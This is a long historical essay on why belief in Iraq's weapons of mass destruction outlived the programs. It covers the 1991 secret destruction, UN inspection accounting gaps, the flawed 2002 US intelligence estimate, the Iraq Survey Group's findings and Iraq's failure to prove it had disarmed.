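# Why Belief in Iraq's Weapons of Mass Destruction Outlived the Programs

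## What Iraq had, what ended in 1991, and what was believed in 2002

Between the 1970s and 1991, Saddam Hussein's government in Iraq built chemical and biological weapons and tried to build a nuclear one. Together these are called weapons of mass destruction, or WMD. Iraq used its chemical weapons on a large scale in the 1980s. After losing the Gulf War of 1991, it ended its nuclear program and destroyed its chemical stockpile, and a few years later it dropped its biological program. Western governments continued to believe that all three programs existed. In October 2002 the US intelligence agencies concluded that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons, and most of them thought it was also rebuilding its nuclear program. In March 2003 a coalition led by the United States invaded Iraq, giving these weapons as its main reason. Investigators then spent more than a year looking for them and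 found no stockpiles.

The term WMD covers nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, which differ greatly in how much harm they can do. A single nuclear weapon can destroy a city, whereas Iraq fired or dropped about a hundred thousand chemical munitions in its war with Iran. Biological agents such as anthrax spores could in principle kill large numbers of people, but only if a bomb or sprayer spreads them well. The three also differ in how easily a state can hide them. Enriching uranium for a bomb takes large plants and specialized machinery. A state can make chemical agents with equipment much like that in an ordinary pesticide factory, and a few biologists with fermentors can grow a small quantity of a biological agent almost anywhere.

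### The programs before 1991

Chemical weapons were the only ones of these that Iraq had used in war. *Iraq's Weapons of Mass Destruction Programs*, the white paper that the CIA published in October 2002, lists the documented attacks. In the earliest, in August 1983, Iraqi forces used mustard agent, which blisters the skin and lungs, against Iranians and Kurds. By March 1984 they were also using tabun, a nerve agent. The attack with the most casualties, at al-Faw in February 1986, killed or injured 8,000 to 10,000 Iranians. In March 1988 Iraqi forces gassed the Kurdish town of Halabja. The CIA put the casualties there in the "hundreds", but other estimates range from 3,200 to 5,000 dead.

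Senior Iraqis were convinced that missiles and 101,000 chemical munitions had saved them in the war against Iran. They also believed that their chemical and biological weapons had helped keep the US army out of Baghdad in 1991. Charles Duelfer, a former deputy head of the UN inspections who later led the American search for the weapons, reported these beliefs in the *Comprehensive Report of the Special Advisor to the DCI [Director of Central Intelligence] on Iraq's WMD* (2004).

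The nuclear program was secret and large. Iraqi scientists were working on an implosion bomb, in which explosives squeeze a core of highly enriched uranium until it detonates. They tried several ways of enriching uranium and got furthest with electromagnetic separation, which used machines called calutrons, and with gas centrifuges. After the invasion of Kuwait in 1990, Iraq also began a crash effort to divert enriched uranium from its reactors, where the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) was monitoring it. War broke out before that effort succeeded, and Iraq never finished a weapon. But it had come closer than Western agencies knew, and their surprise at this influenced how they judged Iraq for the next decade.

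The biological program began inside the Iraqi Intelligence Service in the early 1970s, according to the Iraq Survey Group (ISG), the US-led team that searched the country after the invasion. The ISG published its key findings in 2004, beginning with *Regime Strategic Intent*. The main factory, Al Hakam, stood in the desert about 60 kilometers from Baghdad. Iraq later declared that it had filled 157 aerial bombs and 25 missile warheads with biological agents. Just before the Gulf War, Saddam authorized their use against Israel, Saudi Arabia and US forces, apparently if his rule was in danger or the United States used unconventional weapons first, but he never gave the order.

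Iraq had ballistic missiles to carry such warheads. The Soviet Union had supplied 819 Scud-B missiles, and Iraqi engineers extended the range of some of them to about 650 kilometers, enough to reach Tehran. They called the modified missile the Al Husayn.

### From Kuwait to the invasion

Iraq invaded Kuwait on August 2, 1990. The UN Security Council imposed an embargo within days, and a US-led coalition began an air campaign on January 17, 1991, according to a chronology by the Arms Control Association, a Washington research group. Iraqi forces were out of Kuwait by the end of February.

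The UN Security Council's *Resolution 687 (1991)*, adopted on April 3, 1991, set the terms of the ceasefire. It required Iraq to accept the destruction or removal, "under international supervision", of all its chemical and biological weapons and all ballistic missiles with a range above 150 kilometers. Shorter-range missiles stayed legal. Iraq also had to give up all nuclear weapons work and declare within fifteen days what it had and where. A new body, the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM), would inspect the chemical, biological and missile programs, and the IAEA would inspect the nuclear program. The ban on buying Iraqi goods, including oil, would end once the Council agreed that Iraq had done all this.

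Iraq accepted the UN's disarmament terms on April 6, 1991, but cheated from the start. UNSCOM's *Chronology of Main Events* shows that on April 18 Iraq declared some chemical weapons and 53 long-range missiles, and denied having a biological weapons program. In late June, Iraqi guards fired warning shots to keep inspectors away from vehicles carrying calutrons. Duelfer found that Saddam decided that summer to get rid of his existing weapons. Iraq then secretly destroyed much of what it had hidden, with no inspectors present.

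UNSCOM worked in Iraq for more than seven years. By the CIA's count, it supervised the destruction of over 40,000 chemical shells, bombs and rockets, almost half a million liters of chemical agent, and 1.8 million liters of precursors, the chemicals used to make the agents. Iraq first admitted to a biological weapons program on July 1, 1995. A few weeks later Husayn Kamil, Saddam's son-in-law, who had run the weapons programs, defected to Jordan, and Iraq had to admit that it had concealed much more.

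Iraq stopped cooperating with UNSCOM in 1998, and in December the inspectors left just before four days of American and British bombing. A year later the Security Council replaced UNSCOM with the UN Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission (UNMOVIC), which Iraq refused to admit. For almost four years the only inspectors to enter the country were from the IAEA, which visited a few sites once a year to check Iraq's stock of uranium.

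After the attacks of September 11, 2001, the US government took a much harder line toward Iraq. On January 29, 2002, President George W. Bush placed Iraq in an "axis of evil" with Iran and North Korea. The Arms Control Association's *Disarming Saddam* lists this as the first of many warnings that year. Iraq agreed in September to let inspectors return, and UNMOVIC and the IAEA resumed work in November. The inspectors withdrew about four months later, in March 2003, and the invasion began. By April the Iraqi government had fallen.

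### The 2002 Estimate and what the search found

A National Intelligence Estimate is the joint judgment of all the US intelligence agencies. In September 2002, during the debate about going to war, several members of the Senate intelligence committee asked for one on Iraq's WMD. There had never been an estimate devoted to that subject. The committee later described these events in *The Rapid Production of the October 2002 National Intelligence Estimate*. The agencies completed *Iraq's Continuing Programs for Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2002) within weeks. They had high confidence that Iraq possessed chemical and biological weapons, and moderate confidence in their nuclear forecast. The State Department's intelligence bureau dissented on the nuclear program because it did not think the evidence added up to a compelling case.

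The Estimate was secret, and the public saw only the CIA's white paper, which was noticeably firmer. In the Estimate, the agencies judged that they were "seeing only a portion" of Iraq's efforts and said they lacked specific information on many key aspects of them. The matching line in the white paper says without qualification that Baghdad was hiding large portions of those efforts. The agencies also admitted in the Estimate, but not in the white paper, that they had "little specific information" on the chemical stockpile whose size they were estimating.

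The table sets the Estimate's main claims beside the position before the Gulf War and the ISG's findings.

| | Before the Gulf War | Claim in the 2002 Estimate | ISG's finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear | Secret uranium enrichment and bomb design; a crash effort in 1990–91; no finished weapon | Most agencies: Iraq is rebuilding the program and will probably have a weapon by 2007 to 2009, or within a year if it obtains fissile material abroad | Saddam ended the program in 1991; no evidence of a concerted effort to restart it; the ability to do so decayed year by year |
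| Chemical | Large stocks of mustard and nerve agents, which Iraq had used against Iranians and Kurds | Iraq is again making mustard, sarin, cyclosarin and VX, and probably holds at least 100 and possibly 500 metric tons of agent | Iraq destroyed its undeclared stockpile in 1991; no credible sign of later production; a small number of old munitions |
| Biological | A factory at Al Hakam; by Iraq's own declaration, 157 filled bombs and 25 filled warheads | Every part of the program is active and most parts are larger than before the war; Iraq has mobile production plants; even odds that it is working with smallpox | Iraq destroyed its weapons in 1991–92 and abandoned the program in late 1995; no evidence of mobile plants or smallpox stocks |
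| Delivery systems | 819 Soviet Scud-B missiles, some with extended range | Iraq is hiding up to a few dozen Scud-type missiles, deploying new ones that fly beyond 150 km, and developing drones probably meant for biological agents | No sign of Scud-type missiles after 1991; new missiles did break the 150 km limit; designs for ranges of 400 to 1,000 km, none of which reached production |

A presidential commission under Charles Robb and Laurence Silberman made the same comparison in its Iraq chapter, *Case Study* (2005). It concluded that the agencies had been wrong about nuclear weapons, biological weapons and mobile plants, chemical production and stockpiles, and the purpose of the drones. Missile range was almost the only thing they had got right. For a while they had seemed to be right about the mobile plants too, because troops captured two suspicious trailers in 2003. The ISG judged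 that the trailers were almost certainly designed to generate hydrogen and could not practically have been used to produce a biological weapon.

### How the Iraq Survey Group worked

How far to trust the last column of that table depends on how the ISG reached its findings. During the invasion, before the ISG existed, a military task force searched sites for weapons that might endanger the troops. It had neither the aim nor the means to work out what had happened to Iraq's programs. It left each site soon after searching it, and looters often followed. The Defense Department and the Director of Central Intelligence set up the ISG in May 2003 to investigate properly, with about 1,600 people from the United States, Britain and Australia. *Finding the Truth*, Duelfer's once-secret article for the CIA's own journal, likened the work to a cross between a homicide investigation and a doctoral dissertation.

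The Iraq Survey Group (ISG) had evidence from sites, documents and people. Its teams went to many of the more than 500 sites that intelligence agencies had listed before the war. By September 2004 linguists had scanned some 36 million pages and examined about a third of them, and another 20,000 boxes had just turned up. The most useful evidence came from people. ISG staff interviewed hundreds of Iraqis, including the ministers and scientists held in a camp at Baghdad airport. After Saddam's capture in December 2003, a single FBI agent talked with him for several hours a day over several months. The analysts then checked the accounts against one another and against documents.

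David Kay, the first head of the search, concluded there was no stockpile and left in December 2003. Duelfer took over and had the group study why Saddam had kept or given up weapons at different times, and what he meant to do next. Besides the interviews, his team used the oil ministry's records, which had survived the war in good order, to see what Saddam spent money on when he had it.

Investigators faced serious obstacles. Only a concrete slab remained at many former weapons sites. Insurgents shot at the teams, and two soldiers died protecting an investigation. Most analysts stayed only a couple of months, and Duelfer noted that only the chaplain was there from the beginning until the drafting of the report. The detainees expected prosecution and could coordinate their stories in the camp. Some blamed the dead. Others did not know the truth, since many very senior Iraqis had been unsure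 before the war whether their country had WMD.

Some questions stayed open. In September 2004, Duelfer could not say firmly whether Iraq had moved weapons abroad before the war, and he left a small possibility that mobile biological plants had existed. The following month he told the Senate, as RFE/RL reported, that leftover stocks or a transfer to another country were possible but unlikely. The ISG never got a clear account of how Iraq had disposed of its bulk biological agent. It confirmed the destruction of at least 132 of the 157 declared bombs, doubted that the original number was right, and thought any surviving bomb would hold only degraded agent. These gaps are real, but all are far smaller than the arsenal described in the Estimate. Hundreds of tons of chemical agent, with plants to make more, would have needed storage, transport, guards and many people who knew about them, some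 of whom had strong reasons to bargain with that information.

### Weapons, programs, capability and intent

Iraq's WMD programs "largely ended" after 1991, but "largely" is vague, and people who argue about the case often switch between meanings of "WMD". They may be referring to weapons, programs, capability or intent. A weapon is a finished item, such as a shell filled with mustard agent, or the stored agent itself. A program is an organized effort, with staff, money and orders, to develop or produce weapons. Capability is what a state could make, and how soon, if its leaders decided to. Intent is what the leaders want to do, perhaps only if conditions change. A government can want a weapon, and be able to make it, for many years without having a program.

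The agencies made all four kinds of claim in the Estimate. They said that Iraq had up to 500 tons of chemical agent (weapons), that it was rebuilding its nuclear effort (a program), that it could make a bomb within a year of obtaining fissile material (capability), and that Saddam remained "intent on acquiring" nuclear weapons (intent). Each kind needs its own evidence, because proof that Saddam wanted a bomb would not have shown that anyone was building one.

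The only weapons of mass destruction the ISG reported finding were a small number of old, abandoned chemical munitions. Its laboratories handled both mustard shells and nerve agent rounds. More were likely to surface, because Iraq's stores of conventional ammunition were too large for anyone to check completely. These old munitions were dangerous to anyone who picked them up, but they do not support the agencies' Estimate, which described a stockpile with "much of it added in the last year".

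Iraq's nuclear and chemical weapons programs ended in 1991, but its biological program went on for about four more years. Between 1992 and 1994 Iraq greatly expanded the Al Hakam plant under the cover of making animal feed and biopesticides. The ISG judged that Iraq abandoned the program only in late 1995, when the economy was at its weakest and discovery would have ended any hope of relief from sanctions. Al Hakam was demolished in 1996 under UN supervision. The intelligence service also ran undeclared laboratories that studied poisons for assassinations and tested them on human beings, apparently until the mid-1990s, though the ISG found nothing to connect those tests with military weapons.

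Iraq's missile work never stopped. The UN allowed missiles with a range of up to 150 kilometers, so Iraq could legally keep its engineers and factories busy. After the inspectors left in 1998, it exceeded that limit. In February 2003 the UN ordered Iraq to destroy its missiles of one new model, the Al Samud II, and it was still destroying them when the inspectors withdrew.

Iraq's remaining capability differed greatly from one kind of weapon to another. The ISG thought that by 2003 Iraq could probably have produced large quantities of mustard agent within three to six months of deciding to do so. One former Iraqi specialist estimated that nerve agents would take up to two years, if Iraq could import the phosphorus compounds it lacked. An elementary biological program would have taken a few weeks to a few months. Iraq's nuclear expertise, by contrast, decayed even though the government forbade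 nuclear scientists to leave their jobs or the country and raised their pay in the late 1990s to keep them.

The Congressional Research Service's *Iraq*, a briefing for members of Congress, gives a common verdict that prewar assessments of Iraq's WMD capabilities were mostly wrong and those of Saddam's intentions were probably right. "Capabilities" here must include weapons and programs, which the agencies got wrong. If the word means only the ability to produce weapons, the agencies were partly right, since Iraq could have resumed making mustard agent fairly quickly.

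The ISG concluded that Saddam wanted to restore his WMD after sanctions ended, chiefly because of Iran, and that he meant to concentrate on missiles and battlefield chemical weapons while working toward a nuclear capability step by step. This is its best-known finding after the absence of stockpiles, but the evidence for it is weaker. The ISG found no written plan and no group of officials charged with making one. It relied on what Saddam's lieutenants had gathered from long association with him and from occasional remarks, on Saddam's conversations with the FBI agent, and on spending that preserved weapons-related skills and factories. Much of that spending could also have been meant to repair Iraq's industry, and the ISG said it would not be able to determine which purpose the chemical spending served.

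Duelfer argued that nobody should expect documents from a government in which subordinates survived by guessing what the president wanted. That is a fair description of Saddam's Iraq, but it also means that the lack of documents could not count against the finding, so the finding depends almost entirely on testimony. The witnesses do broadly agree, since virtually no senior Iraqi believed that Saddam had given up WMD for good. Yet in the 1990s senior Iraqis also told Washington, through intermediaries including Duelfer himself, that Iraq might drop its weapons ambitions in return for a security relationship with the United States.

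## How secret destruction left Iraq without proof

Iraq secretly destroyed most of its hidden weapons in 1991 and left few records. For the next twelve years the UN asked Iraq to prove the weapons were gone, but Iraq could not.

### The summer of 1991

When the Security Council set the ceasefire terms in April 1991, Iraq's leaders expected the inspections to be weak and short. They declared some of their weapons and hid the rest. According to UNSCOM's last major report on Iraq's disarmament, *Letter dated 27 January 1999* (1999), they hid two-thirds of their working long-range missiles, as well as chemical munitions, precursors and the whole biological program.

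Iraqi officials, fearing another war with the United States, changed their minds in late June after Iraqi guards fired warning shots near a team of inspectors. The team, led by David Kay, later the first head of the ISG, left with photographs and videotapes of undeclared equipment for enriching uranium. According to the *Comprehensive Report of the Special Advisor to the DCI on Iraq's WMD*, Amir Rashid, a senior official in the weapons industry, then told the scientist Mahmud Bilal to destroy all the hidden chemical and biological munitions within 48 hours. When Bilal said this was impossible, Rashid told him to use the air force and the missile force. Bilal gathered his colleagues, went to the storage sites and began destroying the munitions.

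The work was hasty. Bilal's people mixed 157 tons of a nerve agent precursor into the soil near Fallujah. They forgot 10 tons of a mustard precursor in the city of Samarra and burned it when they remembered it a month later. Iraq never declared it to the UN. They destroyed most of the weapons in July and the rest by the end of the year.

Iraq did not tell UNSCOM about the secret destruction until March 1992. It then admitted only to destroying missiles and chemical weapons, and still denied ever having had a biological program. The ceasefire terms had required international supervision so that someone other than Iraq could confirm what happened to the weapons. Without that supervision, UNSCOM had to dig up the remains and count them, and Iraq said it had destroyed the paperwork as well.

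The ISG's account of the destruction depends heavily on Bilal, which the ISG called a weakness. Physical evidence supports parts of the account. UNSCOM's excavations found about the right amount of the precursor in the soil. They also found the remains of 43 to 45 of the 45 missile warheads that Iraq said it had filled for chemical or biological use and secretly destroyed. But no excavation could confirm how much VX, the most toxic of Iraq's nerve agents, Iraq had dumped.

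### How a material balance works

UNSCOM's main method was the material balance. Inspectors take the number of weapons that a state made or imported and subtract what it used, lost or destroyed:

*acquired − used − lost − destroyed = unaccounted for*

If the records are good, the remainder should be close to zero. But most of the figures for Iraq came from Iraq itself, and UNSCOM warned that it had often accepted the declared totals without being able to check them, so the figures could balance even if they were wrong.

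The method worked best for missiles. The Soviet Union had sold Iraq 819 missiles and gave UNSCOM its delivery records, which included engine serial numbers. Inspectors then dug up engine parts from 83 of the 85 imported missiles that Iraq said it had secretly destroyed. In November 1997 UNSCOM's members were satisfied that they could account for 817 of the 819. But UNSCOM drew up no balance for biological weapons, because it trusted neither the production figures nor the destruction figures.

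These were some of the gaps that remained when the inspectors left in 1998:

| Item | Iraq's figure | What inspectors could not settle |
|---|---|---|
| Imported Scud-type missiles | 819 | 2 missiles |
| Artillery shells filled with chemical agent, mainly mustard | About 70,000 | 550 mustard shells that Iraq said it had lost |
| R-400 aerial bombs | 1,550 made, over 1,000 of them destroyed in secret | About 500 bombs, too badly damaged to count |
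| VX nerve agent | 3.9 metric tons made | How much Iraq made in 1990, and whether it put VX into weapons |
| Fuel for long-range missiles | Over 500 metric tons destroyed in secret | The whole quantity, because Iraq supplied no inventory |

The remainder in a balance is a small difference between large numbers, so even modest errors in those numbers can change it greatly. Iraq declared that it had held more than 200,000 chemical and biological munitions, filled and empty, according to UNSCOM figures reproduced by the Center for Nonproliferation Studies, an American research institute. A one percent error in that total would wrongly add or remove more than 2,000 munitions from the count. The 550 missing mustard shells were less than one percent of the shells that Iraq had filled.

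Iraq's wartime use of chemical weapons was one source of error in its records. The Intercept's *Twelve Years Later, U.S. Media Still Can't Get Iraqi WMD Story Right* (2015) quotes Duelfer, who said that Iraq could hardly have had perfect accounts after firing so many chemical munitions at Iran, and doubted that the United States would have done better. The article adds that Iraq's chemical shells often looked identical to its ordinary ones. Sometimes only an X-ray could tell them apart. An army can easily lose such shells among its other ammunition without trying to hide them.

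Production figures could also be unreliable. Kamil, who ran the weapons industries from 1987, pressed for quantity over quality. A factory manager who exaggerated his output to please him would have recorded weapons that never existed and that inspectors could not find. Iraq also admitted that its figures for how many bombs it had filled with each biological agent were only estimates.

Some of Iraq's figures were lies. In 1992 Iraq declared that it had secretly destroyed 89 missiles, but the real number was 83. According to UNSCOM's *Note by the Secretary-General* (1995), Iraq had added six to hide undeclared tests and its efforts to build its own missiles. Other false entries came to light only after the invasion, when the ISG learned that Iraq had used a few of its R-400 chemical bombs against Shia rebels in March 1991. The UN had listed those bombs as accounted for.

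Even a correct count of missing weapons could not show whether they would still work. Iraq had filled its nerve agent rockets for immediate use, and the agent could degrade within months. UNMOVIC's *Unresolved Disarmament Issues* (2003) judged that any botulinum toxin left from 1991 would no longer be active. But when UNSCOM tested a dozen old mustard shells in 1998, the agent was still 94 to 97 percent pure, which is why the inspectors cared so much about the 550 shells that were missing. The ISG never fully settled what had happened to those shells, and in 2004 it remained concerned that hundreds of chemical artillery rounds might still exist.

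### The 6,500 missing bombs

In July 1998 an UNSCOM inspector opened a safe at Iraqi air force headquarters and found a document on the bombs used in the war with Iran. Iraqi officials took it away from her. More than four years later, Iraq gave it to UNMOVIC. Hans Blix, the Swedish diplomat who led UNMOVIC, described the problem to the Security Council in *The Security Council, 27 January 2003*.

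Iraq had declared that it used 19,500 chemical bombs between 1983 and 1988, but according to the air force document, it had dropped 13,000. If the lower figure was right, another 6,500 bombs must have been left over at the end of the war, and nobody had a record of what happened to them. Blix estimated that they held about 1,000 metric tons of chemical agent, roughly two-fifths of the total Iraq said it had used against Iran.

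Nobody had seen any of these bombs. The gap existed because two sets of Iraqi figures disagreed, and the inspectors did not know which was right. Iraq might have overstated its wartime use to hide bombs, or the air force document might have been incomplete. Iraq claimed the document was incomplete because the officer who compiled the figures in 1995 had left out three airbases, whose records were lost when the bases were occupied in 1991. UNMOVIC asked for the officer's name and was still reviewing this explanation in March 2003.

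The incomplete document now looks like the better explanation, because the ISG found no trace of such a stock and 6,500 bombs would be hard to hide. UNMOVIC gave the exact gap as 6,526 bombs, but in the same paper it wrote that Iraq's inventory of chemical and biological bombs was "presumably eliminated".

### The dispute over anthrax

Anthrax was harder to account for than bombs because biologists with fermentors and nutrients can grow more of it. Iraq said it had made 8,445 liters and destroyed whatever was left at the Al Hakam factory in July and August 1991. A factory report that UNSCOM found credible supported the production figure for 1990, but the records for other years were missing.

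UNSCOM therefore estimated how much Iraq could have made. It calculated 22,000 to 39,000 liters from the capacity of the fermentors, and 15,000 to 25,000 liters from the growth medium that Iraq could not account for. Neither estimate established how much Iraq actually made.

In March 2003, UNMOVIC believed that Iraq had made about 7,000 more liters of anthrax in the first two weeks of January 1991, just before the war. Inspectors had found traces of anthrax at a vaccine plant where Iraq denied making any, and a senior scientist there said the fermentors had been running that month. The extra batch would have needed about 140 kilograms of yeast extract, less than the 167 kilograms Iraq said had been lost or stolen.

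UNMOVIC also doubted Iraq's account of destroying the anthrax. Iraq had ordered its weapons plants to move all dangerous materials out before the bombing began, so it made little sense that the anthrax had stayed at Al Hakam. It also made little sense for Iraq to have brought it back in July, when inspectors might arrive at any time. UNMOVIC concluded that the destruction at Al Hakam had very probably never happened, and that there was a "strong presumption" that about 10,000 liters of anthrax "may still exist".

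After the invasion, Rihab Taha, the scientist who had run Al Hakam, gave the ISG another account, which The Washington Times (2005) reported from a little-noticed passage in the ISG's findings. She said that in April 1991 her staff had moved anthrax from Al Hakam to a bungalow near one of Saddam's palaces, at Radwaniyah, west of Baghdad. Later that year they treated it with chemicals to kill it and poured it on the ground near a barracks of Saddam's guards. BioSpace's *Anthrax Dumped Near Saddam Palace* reports that they never told the inspectors for fear of Saddam's reaction.

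If Taha told the truth, UNMOVIC was right that Iraq had moved anthrax and lied about where the anthrax was destroyed, but wrong to infer that it had probably survived. Her account is testimony and does not establish how much anthrax Iraq had made, but it shows how a government could destroy a weapon and still lie about the destruction.

### Husayn Kamil's defection

By the summer of 1995 Iraq seemed close to getting sanctions eased. UNSCOM had reported in June that it had done most of its work on missiles and chemical weapons. Iraq had at last admitted to its biological program, though not to putting any agent into weapons. Iraq then threatened to stop cooperating unless the Security Council moved toward lifting sanctions by August 31.

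On August 7 Kamil left Baghdad for Jordan. Iraq dropped its deadline within a week and invited Rolf Ekeus, UNSCOM's chairman, to return. Iraqi officials told him that Kamil had hidden important information from the UN and the rest of the government. On August 17 they admitted for the first time that Iraq had filled bombs and missile warheads with biological agents.

Three days later Ekeus complained in public that Iraq had still not given him a single document. As his team prepared to leave, Rashid suggested stopping at a farm that he said had belonged to Kamil. In a locked chicken house they found boxes of more than half a million pages, along with microfiches, videotapes and banned weapons parts. Most of the pages were about the nuclear program. Iraq had insisted for years that it had destroyed all such records. It now admitted that in 1991 officials had ordered the weapons plants to pack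 up their most important papers and hand them to the security services, without written orders or receipts.

Ekeus met Kamil in Amman on August 22, and a member of his team wrote down the conversation in UNSCOM's *Note for the File* (1995). Kamil said that he had ordered the destruction of all chemical weapons, and then that "all weapons - biological, chemical, missile, nuclear were destroyed". He said that Iraq had kept the means to start again, such as blueprints and molds for making missiles, and that Saddam's guards were hiding two missile launchers. He dismissed as a joke the story that he had hidden the documents at his farm.

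Kamil's main claim almost exactly matched what the ISG concluded nine years later, but the inspectors had reasons not to rely on it. Kamil wanted to bring down the Iraqi government and had spent years running the programs that the government had concealed. He was also wrong about some things. He denied that Iraq had started a crash program in 1990 to make a bomb from reactor uranium, although Iraq had already told the inspectors about it. He said that Iraq had never flight-tested a chemical warhead, then that it might have done so once. By the end of September, UNSCOM had learned of three such tests.

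Better support for his claim existed only in Baghdad. On June 19, 1995, Saddam told members of his party that Iraq had no biological, chemical or nuclear weapons. The record of that meeting, the Wilson Center's *Saddam Hussein Meeting with Ba'ath Party Members* (1995), is among those American researchers later obtained and translated.

The documents had more effect than Kamil's words. They convinced UNSCOM that Iraq had badly misled it for four years, and UNSCOM withdrew favorable conclusions it had based on Iraq's declarations. From then on, the inspectors wanted physical remains or documents before they would believe Iraq had destroyed something. This was sensible after so many lies. But Iraq had destroyed its weapons in a way that left little of either, so it could not always meet this standard even when it was telling the truth. The cache also made Iraq's later claims of missing paperwork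 harder to believe, because UNSCOM had caught it hiding half a million pages and reasonably assumed there were more.

Outsiders heard much more about the documents than about Kamil's statement. UNSCOM told the Security Council that October only that it had obtained useful information from the meeting in Amman. American officials, including Bush in a televised speech in October 2002, later cited the defection as proof of Iraqi deceit. The notes became public only in early 2003, when *Newsweek* obtained them, according to Democracy Now!'s March 2003 report *Top Iraqi Defector Says Iraq Destroyed*.

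### From "unaccounted for" to "possesses"

Throughout the dispute, whether Iraq had met its obligations was a separate question from whether it still had banned weapons. Iraq bore the burden of proving that it had met its obligations. In August 1998 it demanded that UNSCOM either show that Iraq still had banned weapons or declare it disarmed. UNSCOM refused, because Iraq controlled the information and the Security Council had told it to disclose everything. But a state that has disarmed may be unable to prove it, because destroying weapons secretly and without records leaves the same gap in the accounts as hiding them.

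The inspectors at first treated whether Iraq could prove it had disarmed as a separate question from whether it still had banned weapons. In January 1999 UNSCOM wrote that it could not verify Iraq's claim to have none. In March 1999 a UN panel of experts agreed that important issues remained open but found that the bulk of Iraq's banned programs had been eliminated, as the Arms Control Association notes. Blix told the Security Council in January 2003 that these reports neither said that weapons remained in Iraq nor ruled it out.

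American officials were less careful. The agencies behind the 2002 Estimate at least had evidence besides the gaps in Iraq's accounting, though much of it was poor. But on October 7, 2002, Bush described a gap as "a massive stockpile of biological weapons that has never been accounted for". The phrase sounds like the inspectors' language, yet they had never established that there was a stockpile.

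The numbers changed in a similar way. The Acronym Institute, a British disarmament group, published a list of demands from that winter that included an explanation of what had happened to "26,000 liters of anthrax". This wording implied that Iraq had made that much, but UNSCOM had estimated only that Iraq might have been able to make an amount in that range.

On February 5, 2003, Secretary of State Colin Powell told the Security Council that there were still "tens of thousands of teaspoons" of anthrax in Iraq. He said of the discrepancy in Iraq's accounts, "This is evidence, not conjecture" (Fox News, 2015). The discrepancy was real, but it was conjecture that the anthrax still existed. A month later, UNMOVIC came close to Powell's conclusion, citing a "strong presumption" but still using the word "may".

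### The contrast with South Africa

South Africa also dismantled its nuclear weapons in secret, but it announced this in 1993, gave the IAEA access to its records and sites, and persuaded the agency that the weapons were gone. In his January 2003 statement, Blix, who had led the IAEA during those inspections, cited South Africa as an example of a country that had decided for itself to disarm and had welcomed inspectors to win trust. Iraq, he said, still did not seem to have genuinely accepted disarmament.

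South Africa destroyed its nuclear weapons in secret and still proved it afterward, but its task was easier than Iraq's. It had only a handful of weapons and had not spent years deceiving inspectors. Iraq had to account for many thousands of shells and bombs, a large share of them used in battle, and for bacteria that it could have grown in any suitable fermentor.

Iraq's own record suggests that the kind of weapon mattered as well as the government's attitude. Iraq lied about all its programs, yet the IAEA (2003) reported that by December 1998 it had no unresolved disarmament issues in the nuclear field, and UNSCOM could account for nearly all the imported missiles. Uranium enrichment needs large plants, which inspectors can look for, and missiles have serial numbers that a supplier can confirm, but neither kind of check was available for a liter of anthrax.

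More openness would still have helped Iraq. Taha could have taken inspectors to test the soil where her staff had dumped the anthrax. The tests might have shown that Iraq had destroyed anthrax there, but probably not how much. In February 2003, Iraq proposed examining the disposal site at Al Hakam with advanced technology, but UNMOVIC doubted that even this would settle the matter.

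## Why Iraq did not clear itself

Missing records explain why Iraq could not prove everything it said, but not why Iraqi officials kept hiding papers and lying about programs that had ended, or why they kept inspectors out of buildings with no weapons in them. *Sanctions with Inspectors* (Pauly 2025), a chapter on Iraq in a book about why threats fail, quotes Bush still asking, years after the invasion, why Saddam had risked a war he was almost certain to lose if he had no WMD.

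After his capture, Saddam conceded to American interrogators that it had been a mistake to destroy weapons without UN supervision. When they asked whether it had also been a mistake to withhold a full account, he said this was a very good question, but he never answered it. Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer, a political scientist at the University of Oslo who has spent much of her career on that question, describes the exchange in her Oxford lecture *Cheaters Dilemma* (2023).

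There is a lot of evidence on this question. Saddam habitually recorded meetings with his advisers, and coalition forces captured the tapes in 2003. Braut-Hegghammer collected private papers from Iraqi scientists and officials, and from the UN inspectors they dealt with.

Saddam's government repeatedly tried to end the sanctions, so indifference to them cannot explain why Iraq did not clear itself. In late 1991 Tariq Aziz, who served at different times as foreign minister and deputy prime minister, told his colleagues that Iraq was collapsing and asked for ideas on how to end the sanctions. In November 1993 Iraq accepted permanent UN monitoring, which it had resisted for two years as a breach of its sovereignty, because it hoped the Security Council would then lift sanctions immediately, but the Council kept them in place. A year later Saddam moved troops toward Kuwait, planning to trade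 their withdrawal for sanctions relief, and had to back down.

### The cheater's dilemma

Braut-Hegghammer (2020), in *Cheater's Dilemma*, argued that if Iraq's leaders revealed more about their weapons, they would prove that they had lied before and make the Security Council less likely to lift sanctions, but if they went on denying, the sanctions would stay. The ceasefire terms made this worse, because lifting sanctions required the Council's agreement, which the United States could block.

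| What Iraq could do | What it might gain | What it could expect to suffer |
|---|---|---|
| Confess everything | Inspectors close their files and sanctions end | Proof of past lies, new questions about old declarations, a possible pretext for attack, and no promise of relief |
| Confess only what inspectors already knew | Fewer secrets given away; France and Russia can argue for relief | Another exposed lie each time inspectors find something new |
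| Deny everything | Secrets stay hidden | Sanctions continue and military strikes become more likely |
| Stop cooperating | No more inspectors near Saddam's guards | Sanctions continue, and the United States and Britain bomb |

Confessing would have done Iraq the least harm in April 1991, before it made its first false declaration. Its senior weapons scientists recommended this because they thought nobody could hide programs with thousands of employees from inspectors who could go anywhere. Kamil overruled them and decided that Iraq would declare only what the outside world already knew. "Don't write about anything except the activities that are known already," he told Jafar Jafar, who was preparing the nuclear declaration. Aziz feared that admitting to banned weapons would give the United States a pretext to attack.

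Kamil's rule meant that Iraq had to guess what the inspectors knew, and the inspectors kept learning more. After they photographed the hidden uranium equipment that summer, Blix, who then led the IAEA, went to Baghdad and offered the Iraqis a way to save face by suggesting that they might have misread the resolution. They insisted that Iraq had no nuclear weapons program, then admitted to one within days. American officials came to call this pattern "cheat and retreat".

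Some of Iraq's lies protected nothing it could still use. At Al-Atheer, where Iraqi scientists had worked on the design of a bomb, inspectors demanded that Iraq either explain the site's purpose better or have its eight buildings destroyed. Saddam let them destroy the buildings. At the centrifuge laboratory, workers stripped the building to its frame, carted off the topsoil and put up an exact replica without traces of enriched uranium. Mahdi Obeidi, who ran the centrifuge program, at first assumed that Saddam wanted to restart it later. Pauly recounts that by 1993 Obeidi had concluded that the inspectors had taken away Iraq's means of building a bomb and that the lying had become mostly a reaction to foreign pressure.

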